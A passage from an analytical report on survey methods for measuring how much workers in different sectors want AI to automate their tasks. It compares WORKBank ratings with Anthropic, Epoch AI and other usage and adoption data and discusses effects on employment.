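Statisticians correct for this with a "design effect", the factor by which such overlap multiplies the variance of a group average. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. With 4.2 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2. A thousand ratings would give about as much information as 500 from separate people, and standard errors would be about 40% larger. The 0.3 is an assumption, because the model Shao and colleagues used has a term for each task but none for each worker. Someone with the data could estimate the correlation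 by adding a worker term.

With this correction, the arts gap is still more than four standard errors. Some of WORKBank's smaller results are less robust. For example, workers with a doctorate rated their desire for automation 0.24 points higher than the comparison group did, which is just significant given the reported standard error of 0.11. A design effect of 2 would raise the standard error to 0.16, and the difference would no longer be significant.

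A difference between sectors may also depend on which occupations were surveyed. Ghia and colleagues studied tasks from only 22 occupations in 12 occupational groups, an average of fewer than two per group. If lawyers were the only legal occupation in such a survey, the result for "legal" would be a result for lawyers. Paralegals might answer differently, and more ratings from the same lawyers wouldn't show whether they do. The arts result in WORKBank is more reliable because it covers several occupations, but editors and graphic designers supply most of its extreme ratings. Recalculating the arts share with one occupation left out at a time would show whether one or two of them create the gap.

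Researchers often assume, without measuring, that pooling makes group averages reliable. *Execution and Evaluation* acknowledges that it checked the reliability of its scores only for single tasks, and inferred that its occupation averages, which pool about two dozen tasks each, are more reliable. For WORKBank, a researcher could repeatedly split the workers in every occupation into two random halves and rank the sectors separately in each half. If the arts came last in nearly every split while the other sectors changed order, that would be more convincing evidence than any formula that the arts' position is not due to chance and that the order of the others may be.

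### How a cutoff magnifies a small gap

The arts gap looks larger when measured by the share of tasks with an average rating above 3 than by the difference in average ratings. The same can happen in any sector comparison, because many tasks have average ratings close to 3.

A small difference between two sectors' average ratings can look large in a chart of the share of tasks that workers want automated. Suppose task averages in each sector follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.47, which the two variances imply for eight ratings per task. Half of the tasks are above the cutoff in a sector with a mean of 3.0 on the five-point scale, compared with only 26% in a sector with a mean of 2.7.

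The share of tasks with an average rating above 3 also depends on the number of ratings per task, even if opinions are identical. With fewer ratings, noise spreads the averages out more. In a sector with a mean of 2.7, about 30% of tasks would average above 3 with five ratings each, 22% with 15, and 12% with enough ratings to remove the noise. An occupational group that was hard to recruit could therefore appear more enthusiastic about automation than another group with the same mean below 3, because fewer people rated each task. If the mean is above 3, having fewer ratings lowers the share instead.

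The real averages in WORKBank are more spread out than in this example. The published shares above 2, 3 and 4 suggest a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a point. The spread may be wider because some tasks have very few ratings and because the 0.47 leaves out variation linked to workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Even with this wider spread, a fall in the mean from 3.0 to 2.7 would cut the share above 3 substantially, from 50% to about 33%.

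Researchers can also choose a different cutoff. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which uses WORKBank to decide how much weight the items in an AI benchmark should get, counts a task only if its average is at least 3.5. It also groups tasks by type of activity and drops three of the 27 groups because they contain fewer than five rated tasks, a sensible precaution that sector comparisons could copy. Here is roughly what different cutoffs would do to the sector results, assuming bell-shaped distributions with the wider spread:

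| Cutoff | Arts, design and media | All tasks | Computer and mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 42% | 74% | 80% |
| 3 (as published) | 17% | 46% | 54% |
| 3.5 | 4% | 20% | 26% |

The arts have the lowest share of tasks that workers want automated at every cutoff, but the size of the gap depends on the cutoff. The arts share is a little over half the share for workers overall at a cutoff of 2.5, and about a fifth of it at 3.5. A fair chart would show each sector's mean with its margin of error, or the whole distribution of task averages, and leave the share above 3 for the text.

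### When workers agree but their sectors differ

A gap between sectors can appear even if workers in both have the same attitude to every kind of task. Take two invented sectors in which workers rate automating record-keeping at 3.6 and automating work with clients at 2.4. The only difference is the mix:

| | Record-keeping tasks | Client-facing tasks | Average desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector A | 70% | 30% | 3.24 |
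| Sector B | 30% | 70% | 2.76 |

The 0.48-point gap is about as large as the estimated gap in WORKBank between arts tasks and all tasks. If the averages for each kind of task have a standard deviation of 0.47, about 66% of tasks in Sector A are above 3, compared with 34% in Sector B. A record-keeper would give the same answer in either sector, but a journalist would probably write that workers in Sector A are much more open to AI.

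Whether this gap counts as real depends on the question. It matters to a software company deciding where to sell a record-keeping tool, because Sector A does have more work that people want to hand over. Someone who wants to know whether workers in Sector B are more attached to their work should adjust for the difference in tasks, usually by calculating what each sector's average would be if both had the same mix. If half of each sector's tasks were of each kind, both sectors would average 3.0.

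O\*NET provides categories for such a comparison. Shao and colleagues linked WORKBank's tasks to broad work activities, and 117 of the tasks fall under "Thinking Creatively." Researchers could compare creative tasks in the arts with creative tasks elsewhere to test whether the arts score low because so much of their work is creative. Other activities have too few tasks to compare sectors. For example, only four fall under training and teaching others.

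The task mix itself can be an artifact of how O\*NET divides up jobs. If it lists updating client files, logging calls and storing contracts as separate tasks for one occupation but combines them in one statement for another, the first appears to have three times as much record-keeping.

### Which tasks and workers are missing?

WORKBank covers 104 of the 287 eligible occupations. Each had to attract at least ten participants, so the survey favors occupations whose members are easy to find on Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. Many barely qualified. Art directors, producers and technical writers had ten participants each, and journalists and public relations specialists had 11. When an occupation has ten participants who each rate about half of its tasks, a typical task average is based on about five ratings.

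The restriction to computer tasks also affects some sectors more than others, since it excludes little of a programmer's job but much of a nurse's. A comparison of computing with health care therefore covers only their computer work and should be labeled that way.

Shao and colleagues compared their participants with official workforce statistics for the same occupations and found broadly similar demographics, though their participants skewed younger. But people of the same age and gender can still differ in their attitude to AI, and those who take online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with technology. If this raises desire for automation equally in every sector, the gaps between sectors remain correct. They would be distorted if an online sample represented programmers well but included only the most technically minded health care workers.

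Differences in recruitment could matter even more. Freelancers on Upwork may fear AI more than salaried staff do, because a client can replace them without dismissing anyone. If many of the editors and designers came from Upwork and most of the managers from Prolific, part of the arts gap would be a difference between freelancers and employees. Shao and colleagues kept personal information separate from the ratings, so they have no breakdown of the final sample by recruitment source. Researchers can't test this explanation with WORKBank and would need a new survey that records employment status.

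Job titles are another weak point, since respondents choose their own. Shao and colleagues reproduce interviews with two aerospace engineers, one of whom was an undergraduate hoping to start a master's degree. The "data architect" quoted earlier as an example of opposition in the arts was a graphic designer who makes architectural presentations and spends a lot of time drafting floor plans. Both could be useful respondents, but neither is typical of their stated occupation. When five people rate a task, replacing one with someone who rates it two points lower reduces the average by 0.4.

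Other surveys screen respondents more strictly but have their own drawbacks. Ranjit and colleagues kept only tasks that at least three workers called very or extremely familiar. This makes the answers better informed but left 12 of O\*NET's 22 occupational groups. About 4% of the participants Ghia and colleagues describe were unemployed, and employment status was missing for another 15%. For *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, workers compared pairs of tasks, and five pairs appeared twice with the order reversed. The researchers removed anyone who answered more than two of the five inconsistently. Repeating a few questions this way in a survey like WORKBank could show how much of the 1.254 within-task variance comes from carelessness and how much from real disagreement.

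Shao and colleagues also present the minimum of ten participants as a partial remedy for workers' limited knowledge of AI. Averaging ten or more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a wrong idea of what AI can do if all the workers share it.

### Should every task count the same?

WORKBank's sector shares weight every task equally. A task that takes ten minutes a month counts as much as one that fills most of the week, and an occupation with 12 tasks counts three times as much as one with four, regardless of how many people work in each.

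Weighting by employment can move a sector across the cutoff. For example, a sector might have two occupations with the same number of tasks, one employing 900,000 people whose average desire for automation is 2.8, and the other employing 100,000 people whose average is 3.4. The sector averages 3.1 with equal weights and seems to lean toward automation, but weighting by employment lowers the average to 2.86, so it seems to lean against it.

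Researchers who want to know how workers in a sector feel about their jobs need to weight tasks by employment and working time, but they may prefer to count each task once if they are looking for kinds of task that AI developers could usefully work on. They could calculate both versions from WORKBank, which recorded how much of the day each worker spends on each task, although the answer options are crude, running from 10% to 100% in steps of 20 or 30 points. When one large occupation supplies most of the employment weight, the sector's result depends heavily on the dozen or so people who represent that occupation.

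### Do workers in different sectors use the scale differently?

Two people who want the same thing may choose different answers, one "A lot" and the other "Moderately." If people in some sectors avoid strong answers, their averages will differ from those in other sectors even if they all want the same things.

A simple remedy is to adjust each person's ratings for their general tendency to rate high or low. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025) does this when dividing work among analysts in a financial services team, normalizing each analyst's stated preferences to correct for optimism or pessimism. That works within a team whose members rate the same types of task. It would be a mistake in a sector comparison based on WORKBank, where workers rate only tasks from their own occupation, because it would remove any difference in what workers want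 along with any difference in how they use the scale. An editor who rates three tasks 1, 2 and 3 and a payroll clerk who rates three others 3, 4 and 5 would look identical after the adjustment.

Anchoring vignettes solve this problem by having everyone rate the same imaginary person. A vignette is a short description of that person, such as "Maria copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet for an hour a day. She would be glad to stop but likes to check the totals herself." Respondents rate how much Maria wants AI to do the task on the same scale they use for their own work. If editors give Maria 3.2 on average and payroll clerks give her 3.7, the editors seem to use lower numbers for the same wish, and researchers can adjust the editors' ratings of their own tasks upward.

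The method works only if both groups understand the description in the same way and apply the same standard to Maria as to themselves. The description must also make her wishes fairly clear. Otherwise an editor who dislikes AI may assume that Maria dislikes it too, and the adjustment will remove a real difference in attitude.

WORKBank has no vignettes, but its ratings of enjoyment and expertise allow a cruder check. If arts workers also gave unusually low ratings for these, their low desire for automation might only reflect a habit of choosing low numbers. High ratings for enjoyment and expertise would rule out that explanation.

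### Many comparisons at once

Several of these studies use 22 major occupational groups, which form 231 pairs. Even if workers in all the groups had identical views, we would expect about 12 pairs to differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. Someone who compares every pair and reports the most striking differences will therefore nearly always find a significant one. WORKBank's 104 occupations form 5,356 pairs, of which we would expect about 268 to differ significantly by chance alone.

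The simplest way to guard against chance findings is to require a larger gap. Comparing each of 22 groups with the overall average takes 22 tests, and dividing the 5% significance level by 22 raises the required gap from about two standard errors to about three. The arts gap exceeds this threshold even after the correction for several ratings per worker. Comparing all 231 pairs of groups would require a gap of about 3.7 standard errors. Researchers can also decide in advance which comparison to test, as someone might now do by testing the arts gap in a new sample.

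The same caution applies to the worker characteristics in WORKBank's statistical model. Of its 82 estimated effects, 26 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce only about four, so most of the 26 probably reflect something real. But 11 of them have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and these are most likely to lose significance once researchers allow for repeated ratings by the same worker.

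### A checklist for published sector comparisons

1. **What does the percentage count?** It may be a share of tasks, workers or ratings. Find the number of each in every sector.
2. **Is the gap bigger than chance?** For two sectors with about the same number of tasks, multiply the standard error of one share by 1.4. Look for a gap at least twice that size, or three to four times if the researchers compared many sectors.
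3. **How many people rated each task, and did each of them rate several?** With fewer than ten ratings per task, ignore rankings of single tasks.
4. **How far apart are the averages?** A large gap in the share above a cutoff may be a few tenths of a point on the original scale.
5. **Do the sectors contain the same kinds of task?** If not, look for a comparison within one kind, such as record-keeping.
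6. **Which occupations represent the sector?** Check whether the result survives without the most extreme one.
7. **Did researchers find the workers in the same way in every sector?** Freelancers in one and employees in another are a warning sign.
8. **What gets more weight?** Equal weights for tasks, working time and employment can each produce a different order.
9. **Could the groups be using the scale differently?** Compare their answers to a question that has nothing to do with AI.

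## Do the judgements match how AI is used?

Workers who talk about their use of AI describe more augmentation than researchers find in usage logs. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals to test its automated interviewing tool. Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmenting and 35% as automating. Claude conversations from August 2025 split more evenly, with 47% augmentation and 49% automation. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the interview figure is a share of people and the log figure is a share of conversations.

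### People and conversations

An interviewee who works step by step with Claude in 60% of her conversations, and hands over the task in the rest, would be right to say that it mainly augments her work. Suppose 65 of 100 people are like her, the other 35 work step by step with Claude in 23% of their conversations, and everyone uses Claude equally often. Then 47% of the logged conversations would be augmentation, even though all 100 people had described their use correctly. The gap between the interviews and the logs could be wider if heavy users delegate more than other people, because the logs include all their conversations while the interviews count each person once.

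Anthropic suggests that the interviewees may differ from Claude's usual users, use different AI products for different tasks, or rework Claude's answers after the conversation ends. They may also see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. The interviewees came from crowdwork platforms, so the comparison doesn't match what each person said with their own behavior.

Reworking is common but usually light. In its July 2026 survey with Ipsos, Epoch AI found that workers used 6% of AI outputs unchanged, made only minor edits to 60% and revised 27% more extensively. Reworking could close the whole gap only if minor edits count as augmentation; otherwise, most of the gap remains.

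Some evidence suggests that people overstate their own part in work they do with AI. All 125 creative professionals in the interviews wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas." In the general sample, 69% mentioned a stigma around using AI at work. That stigma gives people a reason to present AI as a helper, especially in an interview that Anthropic planned to publish.

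The interviews were also about work, whereas only 46% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, were about work in November 2025. Excluding the other conversations would probably widen the gap. In Anthropic's 2026 data, 25% of personal conversations and 20% of coursework conversations mainly produced an explanation, compared with 9% of work conversations. Asking for an explanation normally counts as augmentation, so work conversations alone may show more automation than the published total.

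### How the balance changes with time and product

The comparison also used an unusual month. These are the shares on Claude.ai, with directive conversations (whole tasks handed over) shown separately:

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Of these months, August was the only one in which automation was more common than augmentation. Anthropic said at the time that directive use was accelerating, but concluded after the November data that the August spike had made the trend look faster than it was. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. With November's figure, the gap between interviews and logs is 13 points instead of 18.

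Part of the change between August and November may come from Anthropic's switch to a newer Claude model to label the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that different models can produce different labels. It describes these effects as modest, but the change is also small, at five points.

Businesses use Claude in a more automated way. Many connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), and in November three-quarters of these exchanges counted as automation. Directive use made up 64%, twice the share on Claude.ai. The actual difference is probably smaller, because Anthropic sees each API request and reply in isolation, so a long session of corrections can look like a series of separate orders. Anthropic says the automated share of API use had fallen sharply by February.

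Surveys of workers largely miss this kind of use. If a company's software uses Claude to answer customers' billing questions, no employee takes part in the conversation. An employee who says that AI mostly helps her may be right about her own work and unaware of automation elsewhere in the company.

People also divide the same task with AI differently depending on the product. Anthropic found that a typical conversation that produces a blog post in its chat products has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where Claude can work on its own for long periods, a typical session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. A worker who switches tools could therefore move from augmentation to automation without changing her view of how much she needs to be involved.

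### Whose work do the logs record?

Logs can also be sorted by occupational group, which seems to allow a direct comparison with what workers in each group want. In November 2025, Anthropic matched its conversations to these groups, among others:

| Occupational group of the task | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 36% | 52% |
| Education and library | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and media | 11% | 6% |
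| Office and administrative support | 8% | 15% |

Arts and media tasks are fairly common on Claude.ai, even though WORKBank's arts workers want little automation. But the usage data is grouped by task, and the people asking may have quite different jobs. In Anthropic's 2026 data, over 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, including a lot of fan fiction, and 13% were for work. Similarly, managers make up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers mostly bring Claude other kinds of work.

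Bick and colleagues found a more general problem with these labels. An O\*NET task usually combines a basic activity, such as editing, with the purpose it serves in an occupation. Classifying a conversation correctly therefore requires knowing the user's job, which the text often doesn't reveal. For example, if the hospital accountant asks a chatbot to tidy the wording of her budget report, her task is preparing a budget report, but an automated classifier will probably choose "Edit written materials or documents". If researchers then convert tasks into occupations, they may credit her work to editors, in arts and media.

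This can greatly distort the results. In data from OpenAI's ChatGPT, "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of use, but only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. The ten most common activities make up 46% to 61% of use in logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 22% in a survey by Bick and colleagues that starts from people's occupations. Across 332 activities, the survey's shares correlate at 0.34 with Claude's, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. Correlations between the logs are also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

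Even perfect labels wouldn't show how many workers use AI for a task. Bick and colleagues break down a task's share of conversations like this:

share of conversations = (task's share of all work × share of workers using AI for it × conversations per use) ÷ total conversations

Suppose two tasks are equally common and 40% of the workers who do each one use AI for it. If one takes 12 conversations and the other takes three, the first will look four times as important in the logs.

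The survey is also limited, because respondents can choose only from the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for their occupation. An accountant therefore can't report editing, and editing's 0.1% share in the survey is as artificial as its 15.1% share for ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues suggest that a list of basic activities would suit conversation logs better. But the survey records each person's job, which is a clear advantage for comparing sectors.

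### Which workers use AI?

Bick and colleagues surveyed US workers aged 18 to 64 in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked each person which of the ten activities they do and which of those generative AI regularly helps them with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Among those who read documents for technical information or prepare research reports, about 61% used it for that activity. None of the workers who collect specimens from patients or drive trucks to work sites used it for those activities. No activity had a usage rate above 70%.

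The results for clerical workers are especially relevant, because record-keeping is what WORKBank's workers most want to hand over. Bick and colleagues used the 2023 exposure scores to predict how many people in each occupation would use AI, and compared the predictions with actual use:

| Occupation | Use AI for work | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
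| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have fewer technical skills and weaker incentives to use AI, and that standardized procedures and confidentiality rules limit their use of it. Chief executives, by contrast, can largely decide how they work. The survey doesn't test these explanations directly.

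Some of the figures for individual occupations are imprecise. Bick and colleagues include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a percentage from 20 people can have a standard error of 11 points. That may be why 60.7% of construction equipment operators appear to use AI, three times the predicted rate. The clerical gap is more believable because it appears in many similar occupations.

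Whether a worker uses AI for an activity depends more on the worker than on the activity. The activity explains about 11% of the variation in use. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, but adding only age, sex, race and education raises it to 13%. In WORKBank, similarly, only 5% of the variation in workers' desire for automation comes from differences between tasks.

Experience may be one reason. Among current users with similar jobs and backgrounds, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks. This gap could also arise because enthusiasts start earlier and use AI for more tasks, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks are ones that most people use AI for. These workers were more likely to use it for the remaining task too. A 10-point rise in use across a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points in the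 remaining one. If experience leads people to use AI for more tasks, a sector with little AI use today could catch up quickly without any change in its tasks.

### Answers and logs from the same people

The Economic Index Survey avoids one weakness of the interview comparison because Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their own use of Claude. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June 2026 and excluded anyone with fewer than five. It then compared four measures of exposure by occupation:

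| Measure | Share of tasks that... | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | people already do with Claude | Generally below reported exposure |
| Reported exposure | respondents think AI could do entirely on its own today | Higher in occupations with more observed or theoretical exposure |
| Anticipated exposure | respondents think AI could do on its own in 12 months | Above reported exposure by about the same amount across occupations |
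| Theoretical exposure | a language model could do in principle | Generally above reported exposure |

Respondents' judgments therefore seem to reflect real differences between occupations. The survey asked what AI *could* do alone, and people may never have given it many of those tasks, so the answers don't support Anthropic's other conclusion, that respondents use AI for more than its measure of observed exposure shows. Respondents also do only some of the tasks in their occupation, and they use AI more than most people.

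Anthropic treats theoretical exposure as an upper limit. If that measure comes from the 2023 exposure ratings, as in the company's earlier work, the limit is based on what a much older model could do. A respondent whose answer exceeded the limit might have seen what newer models can do.

Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. Software engineers and construction managers expected about the same increase. AI could be improving evenly across occupations, or respondents may be applying a general belief about AI's progress to whatever job they have. Their answers about today are better evidence of how sectors differ than their forecasts are.

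People with a larger share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work, and they were more optimistic about how it would affect them over the next year. They more often expected it to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The link was strongest for pay and finding a job. They were also more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely as others to say they were learning more.

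Delegation may not be what makes these workers optimistic, since people already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. Anthropic found that accounting for how long people had used Claude made little difference to the link, but early adoption is only a rough sign of enthusiasm. Workers who can choose what to delegate may also have secure jobs and some control over their day. Anthropic also acknowledges that people can lose skills without noticing.

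The result also doesn't show how people in an occupation feel overall. In Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users in December 2025, worries about displacement were most common among early-career workers and in occupations where Claude does the most work. Programmers as a group worry more than other people, though an individual programmer who delegates a lot may be hopeful.

The survey's sample is far from typical of the workforce. About 30% of respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% are women. The share of women's sessions that are automated is about 7 points lower than men's, even within similar occupations, so a more balanced sample would probably show less delegation. Comparisons between respondents are more reliable than the overall percentages, but they also leave out people who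 tried AI and gave up on it.

### How much of a task does AI do?

Epoch AI's survey gives a better picture of US workers because it used an Ipsos panel recruited from a random sample of addresses. One in five workers said AI had taken over a task from a coworker or contractor. They most often named data analysis (7.1% of all respondents), ahead of reading documents (5.7%) and keeping records (5.3%).

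For most tasks, AI does only part of the work. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% use AI for that task, but only 10% said AI does most or all of it. That share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. These answers fit the interviews, in which most professionals described AI as helping them. They can also fit the logs, because an analyst who has Claude clean a dataset in a single directive conversation has automated one step but still does most of the analysis herself.

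The one-in-five figure includes handovers of any size, so it does not measure lost jobs. A manager who used to ask a colleague for a quick chart could answer yes, and so could a firm that had dropped a contractor entirely. For data analysis, more respondents reported such a handover than said AI does most or all of the task in their own work, which suggests that the work handed over may often be only part of the task.

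Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. In both groups, about one in six tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI notes that people may hand over more of the work when they are in a hurry, or that AI may be good at the tasks they hand over. The difference therefore doesn't show that an employer would save time by automating tasks that people now share with AI.

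### Would workers accept what AI produces?

Low use could mean that AI isn't good enough. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this by asking workers with relevant job experience to rate AI's output. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each of over 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text, and collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 language models. Raters judged on a nine-point scale how a manager would view each answer. A score of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing, which the researchers count as augmentation. A score of 7 or more meant it was usable without edits, which they count as potential automation.

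Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The results varied by occupational group:

| Occupational group | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Arts, design and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
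| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Repair work ranks first only because the study leaves out its physical tasks, such as fixing an engine, which a model can't do, though it might write the mechanic's service report. Some of the other differences come from task length. Success falls by about 6.6 points when a task takes a person ten times as long, which could account for about five points of the eight-point gap between office support and computing.

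AI succeeds about as often at arts tasks as at computing, management and business tasks, yet workers in the arts want far less automation than workers in the other three groups, so AI's ability to do the work can't explain that gap. AI also does well at office work, and many clerical workers want to hand record-keeping over to it, but few of them use AI.

Mertens and colleagues found that newer AI models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most occupational groups. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, models would succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. This even progress matches the even expectations in Anthropic's survey. But on JobBench, which tests agents on longer projects with files and software, agents improved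 much faster in engineering than in computing, so progress may be less even on more demanding work.

The raters judged 60% of answers fit to use as they were, but workers in Epoch AI's survey used only 6% of AI outputs unchanged. The tasks and models differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The test also gave the models all the information they needed, whereas a real budget report can depend on details the model may not have, such as an invoice that one department booked to the wrong month. Workers may also make small edits to a good draft because their name is on it. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured capability, and that cost, regulation and the difficulty of supplying the right information can limit use.

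### Does low use mean unmet demand?

Shao and colleagues compared their WORKBank data with usage logs and found that the ten occupations with the highest average desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude.ai use in December 2024 and January 2025. They see a mismatch between what workers want and how people use AI, and suggest that early adopters and particular kinds of job dominate the logs.

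The official US classification has 867 detailed occupations, so any ten would account for about 1.2% of Claude use if every occupation had an equal share. The 1.26% for these ten is close to that. It would be low if the ten employed many people, but two of those near the top of WORKBank's list of tasks, tax preparers and public safety telecommunicators, each employ only around 100,000. If all ten were that size, they would make up about 0.6% of US jobs, and their share of Claude use would be about twice their share of employment. However, if Shao and colleagues counted only use that matched WORKBank's 104 occupations, an equal share would be 9.6%, and 1.26% would be low.

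Claude's unusual user base also lowers the figure. According to *Who Uses AI?*, computer and mathematical occupations account for about 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. If computing's share of conversations matched its share of employment and the other occupations' shares grew in proportion, the 1.26% would rise to about 1.8%, assuming none of the ten are computing occupations. If there is a shortfall, programmers' heavy use explains some of it, but it could not account for a large one.

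Misclassified conversations also add uncertainty. A payroll clerk who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula may be counted as a programmer. Bick and colleagues consider occupation shares from conversation logs likely to be inaccurate for this reason. Because the total is only 1.26%, relatively few such errors could change the result.

The 1.26% is therefore weak evidence of unmet demand, but other data provide better evidence. Of the ten tasks in Epoch AI's survey, workers were least likely to use AI for maintaining records, at 25%, although record-keeping dominates WORKBank's list of the tasks workers most want automated. Data entry keyers and medical secretaries also use AI much less than their exposure would predict, so at least some clerical workers probably want help that they don't have.

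A chatbot may not be the help clerks want. A clerk who wants AI to record pay corrections needs a system with access to the payroll software, and she can't set that up from a chat window if her employer controls the software. Businesses use Claude's API to process invoices and schedule appointments, and office support makes up a larger share of use on the API than on Claude.ai. Shao and colleagues' comparison covers only Claude.ai, so it would leave out any automation that clerks asked for and their employers had already provided.

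Researchers could test for unmet demand more directly by comparing WORKBank's ratings with Bick and colleagues' downloadable adoption rates. They should include all 104 occupations, because chance partly explains which ten have the highest averages, and allow for differences in exposure. If use were still lower where workers want more automation, unmet demand would be a reasonable explanation. To find out what prevents use, they would also need to ask workers whether their employer allows AI and whether the AI can access the systems they work with.

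## What do the ratings say about jobs in a sector?

If a payroll clerk's employer buys a system that records pay corrections, the number of payroll clerks could fall, stay the same or rise. The result depends on factors that WORKBank's workers and experts did not rate: how many employers adopt AI, how much labor it saves, whether prices fall, how much more customers then buy, and whether new tasks appear.

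### From a task to a number of jobs

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78% of US firms used some form of AI, while a Census Bureau survey found that 18% of US businesses did in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such differences to timing, question wording and who responds. Even the higher figure doesn't imply much saved labor, because it includes any firm that drafts text with a chatbot. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

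How much labor AI saves depends on how much time a task takes, as well as on whether AI does the task alone or helps a worker do it. Suppose credit analysts spend 40% of their time judging risk and 20% gathering data. AI could help them judge risk in half the time, or it could gather the data on its own. Most researchers would call the first augmentation and the second automation, but both cut the labor needed for each credit assessment by 20%.

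If competition forces the firms to lower their prices, banks may order more assessments. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If s is the share of labor saved, p the fall in price and e the elasticity, then:

employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s) × (1 − p)^(−e)

The first part is the labor needed for each assessment, and the second is the number of assessments sold. With a 20% saving in labor, employment changes as follows:

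| Elasticity of demand | Prices fall by 20% | Prices fall by 10% | Prices stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% | −20% |
| 1 | No change | −11% | −20% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% | −20% |

Even if the raters are right about every task, a sector can therefore lose a tenth of its jobs when AI only augments people, or gain as many when AI automates whole tasks.

The first column is optimistic, because prices fall by the full 20% only if labor is the firms' only cost and AI is free. If wages make up half of their costs, the saving lowers total costs by 10%, as in the middle column, and employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.1. Firms with little competition might keep the saving as profit, and employment would then fall by 20% whatever the elasticity.

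How much demand grows when prices fall probably differs a great deal between sectors. The law determines which companies need an audit, so cheaper audits may not lead to many more of them, while cheaper software may lead a business to want many more programs. None of the surveys of workers or experts covered so far measures this response to prices, although it can determine whether a sector gains or loses jobs.

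The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo analyze the same problem by dividing production into tasks that either people or machines can do. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* distinguishes a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from people, from a productivity effect, which raises the demand for labor. The last column of the table corresponds to displacement alone, and the other two add the extra sales from lower prices. The demand for labor rises if the productivity effect is larger and falls if the displacement effect is larger, but automation always reduces labor's share of output. A sector could therefore employ more people while a smaller share of what it earns goes to them.

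Technology also creates new work for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In the worst case in the first column, new tasks such as investigating the assessments that AI gets wrong would have to add about 12% to the remaining work to restore employment to its old level. Some new work has already appeared. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and about 3% said they had lost one because of it. Those are only about 75 and 38 people. The survey also leaves out jobs that employers would have advertised if not for AI, because nobody knows that they missed one.

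### Does automating use go with fewer jobs?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known test, uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so exposure made little difference for workers of all ages together.

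Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

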